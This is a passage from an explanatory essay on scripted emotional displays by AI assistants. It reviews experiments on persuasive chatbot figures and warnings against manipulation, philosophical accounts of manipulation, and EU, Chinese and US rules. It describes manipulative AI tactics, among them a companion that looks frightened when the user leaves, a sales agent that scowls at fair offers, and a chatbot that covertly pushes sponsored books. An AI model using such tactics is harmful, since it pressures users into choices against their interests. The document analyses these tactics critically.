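If a face adds to this kind of pressure, a chatbot with a visible figure should influence people more than the same chatbot in text. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports an MIT Media Lab experiment that seems to show this. The researchers randomly assigned 576 American adults to six groups. Four groups talked aloud about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes with a figure on the screen: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text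 chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

Before and after, everyone chose one product from each of four pairs (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). The two products in a pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score is the number of low-packaging choices, from 0 to 4.

| Group | Average rise in score | Advantage over text chatbot (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.604 |
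| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.506 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.398 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.504 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | – |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – |

The β values are numbers of products, adjusted for people's starting scores and characteristics. A β of 0.398 means that people who talked to the unnamed woman chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than similar people who typed. All four advantages over the text chatbot were statistically significant, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The text chatbot did no better than no conversation at all.

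This is a clear difference between two ways of presenting an assistant, but it isn't evidence about facial expression. The best comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary personality and the same facts to draw on. Even these two differed in at least three ways, since the woman had a picture and a voice and let people speak instead of type. Any of these could have caused the difference.

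The wording also differed, which is another possible cause. An automated classifier labelled 84 per cent of the text chatbot's passages as prompts for reflection, compared with 72 per cent of the woman's. Nobody checked the classifier against human judgement, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

The faces apparently did not move. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn mention, in a passage about computing costs, that participants saw "static visual assets". If the figures were still pictures, no participant saw a face change expression.

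The outcome was also very different from paying for a subscription, since nobody bought or received any products and the greener choice cost no more. The group without a conversation improved by more than half a product, which suggests that just repeating the task made people think about packaging. A spoken conversation may have made it even clearer what the researchers hoped for. The figures had no detectable effect on questions closer to a real sacrifice. No group pledged significantly more of a study bonus to a climate cause, or was more willing to share climate information, than the group without a conversation.

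### Whether emotion in the conversation made a difference

The whale came closest to pleading of any character in this experiment. It spoke as a victim, describing how the water around its family had changed, and 22 of the 97 people who talked to it mentioned affected animals or their habitat in their comments afterwards. It did not improve people's choices significantly more than the unnamed woman, who had no such story, but it did improve their attitudes to the environment more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

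The whale may have had a longer effect. About half of the participants returned roughly two months later, some of them after another session with the same figure. Only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group that had no conversation, by about 0.66 products. But it did not choose reliably more than the groups that talked to the other figures, so this is only a hint that people remember a sympathetic victim. If the effect is real, it came from the whale's words, voice or picture, not from a scripted expression.

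There is a similar but weaker hint about anger. Conversations with the Thunberg figure scored highest on an automated measure of anger, and the participants who talked with it made the largest gain. But the measure included what the participants said, the conversations also scored highest for sadness and disgust, and the gain was not significantly larger than the other groups' gains.

### Other comparisons of text, voice and face

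Other experiments have found less benefit from a voice or a body. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a virtual-reality study by Lim, Schmälzle and Bente in which a visible figure made people feel more strongly that someone was there but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. They also cite *Future You*, in which people talk to an AI version of their future self. Its text, voice and animated versions had similar effects on the main outcomes. Hamada and Gu mention a four-week trial in which participants who used a chatbot by voice did not differ significantly from those who used it by text, either in loneliness or in time spent with other people.

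De Melo's phone-sale study fits these results, since written anger and facial anger had about the same effect. So does the virtual-reality research described earlier, in which believing that a person controlled a figure changed people's impressions of it but not their behaviour. A visible figure seems to change how a conversation feels more reliably than it changes what people do.

Some evidence suggests that movement alone can matter. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a 2005 study by Bailenson and Yee, which found that a virtual figure could persuade people more by mimicking their gestures without their noticing. Mishra and colleagues tested a robot with facial expressions chosen by GPT-3.5, with mismatched expressions, and with none. Participants did better at the sorting game when the robot's expressions fitted the conversation. That result concerns help with a shared task, where people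 have no reason to resist, and it covers a mixture of emotions.

### How to test the expression alone

An experiment that isolates the effect of a scowl must change only the expression and keep the words, voice and figure the same. Deskmate partly supports such an experiment. It can run the same commercial assistant with no figure, a still figure or one whose mouth moves with the voice, and participants can use it online from their own computers.

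Because a face can also change the conversation, Hamada and Gu recommend playing the same recorded speech to everyone. They warn against correcting for the change statistically afterwards, since adjusting for something the face has caused would undo the benefit of random assignment.

For the subscription example, every participant could hear the same recorded reply after declining, such as "Are you sure? You'll lose access on Friday." Each would see either a still face, a neutral face with a moving mouth, an angry face or a frightened one. Comparing the angry face with the neutral moving face would show the effect of the expression, and comparing the neutral moving face with the still one would show the effect of movement. Participants should spend their own money, or at least money they would otherwise keep.

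Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect of the expression (d = 0.2). De Freitas and colleagues had about 190 in each group, which was ample to detect the effect of a needy plea (d = 0.43) but would often miss an effect half that size.

### What a face would probably add

Until someone runs that test, the results for written farewells are the best guide, and they give a company little reason to add anger or fear. The most effective reply relied on curiosity, which a scowl would not arouse. A frightened face would suit the needy plea, which was the least effective reply and among the most disliked. An angry face would suit physical restraint or pressure to answer. Those replies drew about one extra message from each person, but partly by making people angry, and the ultimatum game described earlier suggests that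 people become less willing to agree when they see an angry face.

A face might put pressure on users less noticeably than words. The harm to the company rose mainly when people recognised a reply as manipulative, and "Please don't leave, I need you!" is easy to recognise. A slight widening of the eyes as the user reaches for the cancel button is much subtler, and might make them hesitate without arousing suspicion. Bailenson and Yee's result makes this more plausible, although mimicry is a different kind of signal. But people also have trouble recognising anger and fear at low intensity, so a designer would need an expression weak enough to escape notice and strong enough to have an effect. It is not known whether such an expression exists.

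Facial pressure would also be harder for outsiders to document. The Reddit complaint was a screenshot of a sentence, but a screenshot shows a scowl only if the user takes it at the right moment. If the audit of 1,200 farewells had covered faces, with three seconds of video for each reply, it would have produced an hour of video. FACS coding usually takes 100 minutes per minute of video, so a trained coder would have needed 100 hours to describe the movements. Software could speed this up, but someone would still have to decide which expressions put pressure on the user.

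## When an emotional display counts as manipulation, and what the law forbids

A scripted scowl might get some users to buy a subscription they had declined. A discount or a good argument might do the same, and few people would call those manipulation. Whether the scowl counts as manipulation depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. Under EU law, the answer also depends on how much harm the scowl does.

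### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, collects the main definitions and the objections to them. In an influential definition, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits an animated face whose eyes widen too slightly for anyone to notice. The usual counterexample is the guilt trip. A mother who sighs that she will just spend Christmas alone hides nothing from her son, who knows what she wants, but most people would say she is manipulating him. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who manipulates a parent by nagging for a new phone doesn't hide the intention either.

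Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means changing what people do without engaging their deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That definition is too narrow, because the son in the example does deliberate, though guilt influences him. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes shocking pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview.

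In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that those efforts fall short. The smoking pictures aren't manipulative by this test, because they help smokers respond to a reason they really have. The encyclopedia's objection is that such theories must specify which reasons count, for example whether moral reasons do or only those that serve the person's own interests.

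Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello jealous even though his wife is faithful. Emotional blackmail is a difficult case for this definition, because someone who gives in to a friend's sincere threat to sulk has not believed anything false.

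Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King instead described manipulation as pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees for the sake of their relationship. Iago is a counterexample to this view because he manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without pressuring him. Most philosophers who hold the view therefore claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

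Each account leaves out cases that another covers. Some philosophers count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition, and that cases just resemble the clear examples more or less closely. This disagreement matters less for judging a product than it might seem, because the accounts often agree about particular cases.

### Four test cases

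Consider four scripted displays:

1. A driving assistant looks frightened when it detects a cyclist in the driver's blind spot.
2. A companion character looks frightened when the user says goodbye.
3. A sales agent looks angry when a customer makes a fair counter-offer.
4. The same agent looks angry at the same offer, beneath a label that reads "This assistant's expressions are scripted."

The table gives the answers that each account seems to imply. For bypassing reason, it uses Renzo's version.

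| Is it manipulation? | Driving assistant | Companion | Sales agent | Sales agent with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only if the user can't easily tell what the face is for | Yes, if the customer can't easily tell that the anger is a tactic | Probably not |
| Interfering with reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the anger still works |
| Faulty beliefs or emotions | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it is meant to cause unwarranted guilt or worry |
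| Pressure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less |

The driving assistant passes every test. Its fearful expression suits the situation and draws attention to a danger the driver has good reason to avoid, and any pressure on the driver comes from the cyclist rather than the assistant. It would no longer pass every test if it also looked frightened whenever the driver passed a garage that competes with the manufacturer's own.

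The companion fails three of the tests. The user is in no danger, and there is no good evidence that the character is either, so its fear gives the user no reason to stay. The account of manipulation as hidden influence does not easily cover this case, because the character's terror of being left is obvious. That seems to be a weakness of the account rather than a defence of the character.

In the sales case, the customer's offer is fair, so the agent's anger falsely suggests that the customer has been unreasonable or that the company can't go any lower. If the agent looked angry only at offers below the company's real limit, its anger would give the customer useful information, though it might still put pressure on them.

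### Whether a display without a feeling deceives

Whether a machine deceives people by looking afraid without being afraid depends on whether they come to believe something false, and they can draw several beliefs from the same face. The driver might believe that the assistant is afraid, which is probably false, and that there is a danger nearby, which is true. Only the second belief affects the driving. Similarly, when a parent puts on an angry voice because a child is running towards a road, the child correctly believes that the road is dangerous, despite being wrong about the parent's mood.

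Many people don't seem to believe that these machines have feelings. People who met the Einstein android, for example, thought it had almost no capacity for emotion. But a customer who is certain a sales agent feels nothing can still conclude from its scowl that the offer was too low. So for warnings and bargaining, it matters more whether the implied message is true than whether the machine has the feeling.

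The companion is different because its message is about its own feeling. "I'm frightened of being left" gives the user a reason to stay only if the character can be frightened. If it could be, its face would not deceive anyone, but the company would have built a character to suffer at every goodbye, which would be worse than deception.

### Labels and warnings

A label can correct the belief that an agent's anger is spontaneous, but the anger can still affect a customer in other ways. The customer might worry that the agent will withhold a discount, or might find the face unpleasant and want it to stop.

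No one has tested such a label on an emotional face, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested one on sales talk. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61.2 per cent did. When the researchers warned the chatbot's users about the promotion and marked the books "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one.

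That last reduction was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect of the label and warning could be anywhere from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. They may help a little, but they clearly don't undo the chatbot's influence. A label might work better against scripted anger, because people's response to anger depends more on who or what is behind it than their response to a book recommendation does.

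Salvi and colleagues also told the chatbot to hide that it was promoting anything. People then identified the promoted books even less accurately (9.5 per cent, down from 17.9), but fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7 per cent). Hiding the influence also weakened it, which is some reassurance about subtle facial expressions.

A warning at the moment of pressure may work better than a permanent label. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 American adults used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were scripted to include a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, a biased comparison of two hotels or a claim to human experience. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten.

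Some participants had help from an animated dog beside the chat, which either briefed them beforehand or barked when separate software detected a tactic:

| Help (30 people each) | Manipulative replies flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
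| Warning at the time, written answer required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Compared with no help, only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed suggestions, by 18 percentage points (plausible range roughly 8 to 28). The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so it is too early to conclude that requiring an answer is a mistake.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. That may be right, but people may also have seen no need to flag a message when a dog was already barking at it. This second explanation less easily accounts for why they also did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards.

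Following fewer suggestions is also not always an improvement, because advice that comes with flattery can still be good. The hotel choice is a better test because the chatbot promoted a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissable warning.

The tactic closest to an emotional display was claiming human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread. People flagged it more than any other tactic, but only 14 per cent of the time, and they followed 73.3 per cent of the suggestions that came with it. There was no version of the same advice without the claim, so this doesn't show that the claim persuaded anyone.

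The watchdog software analyzes only text, so it would miss a scowl. A version for faces would have to monitor the screen and detect, for example, a change in the assistant's expression just after the user pressed "No thanks". Its bark would also be a scripted display, and like the frightened driving assistant's fear, it would be defensible as long as it mostly responded to something real. The existing software raises false alarms on about four replies per person.

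After their experiment with talking figures, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn recommended that companies disclose sponsorship and persuasive aims, get consent before personalising persuasion, and make it easy to decline. They did not test whether these measures work.

### Attempts that fail and effects nobody intended

In the invented example at the start, a scowl changed the decisions of three users in 100. It is less clear whether the company wronged the other 97, who saw the scowl and kept their money. If manipulation is wrong because it harms people or undermines their choices, the company did them little or no wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that harm can't be the whole explanation, since it seems possible to wrong people by manipulating them for their own good.

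Claudia Mills's account of manipulators suggests a different answer. She writes that manipulators treat reasons as levers and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. On this view, the company treated all 100 users as devices to operate, including those the scowl did not influence. Sophie Gibert disagrees, arguing that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. It is hard to name a right that a scowl infringes when it has no effect. Mills's view seems closer to how people judge a swindler whose victim sees through the trick. Even so, the wrong done to someone who barely noticed a scowl must be small.

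A company might also end up with a scowling assistant without intending to manipulate anyone, if its software tries hundreds of expressions and keeps those that sell the most subscriptions. This wouldn't be manipulation under theories that require intent, but it would be under Michael Klenk's. He thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their method reveals any reasons to the person they influence, and a company that keeps whichever face sells best without asking why fits that description well.

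### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on it two days later. Those guidelines, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, list four conditions, all of which must hold:

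1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

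The second condition is broad, covering stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, which could include a flash of fear on an animated face. It also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, so the Act goes further than the hidden-influence account. The last two conditions are much narrower. The distortion has to be substantial, and the guidelines suggest that brief, reversible effects may not count as significant harm unless they happen often.

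A companion that looks frightened at one goodbye and delays the user by a minute would therefore almost certainly be legal, but one that did so every night might not be. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That would help protect a child attached to a character, but an adult who is merely lonely does not obviously fall into any of these groups.

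The sales agent is even less likely to break the ban. Suppose its anger costs a customer €100 for a yearly subscription. Few regulators would call that harm significant. If 300,000 customers give in, the company collects €30 million. The European Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also says the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so many small losses may not be enough. The ban is more relevant to large sums. Newswav's *Europe bans emotion-tracking artificial intelligence under landmark AI rules*, a news report on the guidelines, mentions designs that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments.

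EU consumer law suits the sales case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that a scripted angry expression is likely to have that effect, which would be hard to do from the experiments on angry faces.

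The label would help the company but not fully protect it. The Act separately requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the guidelines, such notices reduce the risk of deception, but a technique can still fall under the ban if it distorts people's behaviour despite the notice. Consent does not make a banned practice lawful either, according to *Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to the prohibitions. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

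### Rules on detecting emotions

News reports about the AI Act and emotions are often about machines that detect feelings rather than machines that display them. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, for example, reports that employers may not use AI to track their staff's emotions. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety uses. It has no matching rule about displays, so an employer's AI assistant may look upset with a worker unless that amounts to banned manipulation.

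A sales agent that scowls whenever a customer refuses doesn't need to detect the customer's emotions. One that watches the customer's face and scowls only when they look uncertain is both detecting emotion and displaying it. The workplace ban on emotion recognition would not stop this second agent, because the customer is not an employee, but the company would still have to comply with data protection law when it processed the customer's image.

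### China and the US states

China's rules on human-like AI, which took effect in mid-July 2026, directly target emotional dependence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reports that they focus on companions with human-like personas, ban minors from having relationships with AI, and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental crisis. One motive, according to the press reports she cites, is concern that people who fall in love with chatbots won't have children.

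China's internet regulator released a draft in December 2025 that addressed the two cases here more specifically. It required providers of emotional companionship not to obstruct users who want to leave, and to stop the service promptly when a user asks. A frightened face that appears when a user says goodbye and keeps the conversation going would probably conflict with these rules. The draft also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, which could include scripted anger at a fair offer. But it applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so it might not cover a sales agent that only haggles over a price.

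American states have concentrated on disclosure and on users in crisis. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours in a long conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar crisis procedure. It also requires operators to identify the chatbot as AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.

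As enacted, neither law prohibits a companion from looking frightened when the user says goodbye. Judging by the earlier experiments with AI labels, the required reminders would do little to reduce that expression's influence. Both laws exclude bots that only provide customer service, so they usually wouldn't cover the sales agent, which would instead fall under general laws against deceptive business practices.

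Companions are not always easy to tell apart from other AI products. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a Stanford report produced after a workshop with researchers and AI companies, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". People also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support. Someone who has confided in an assistant for months might respond to its frightened face much as a companion app's user would, even if the company sells the assistant as a work tool.
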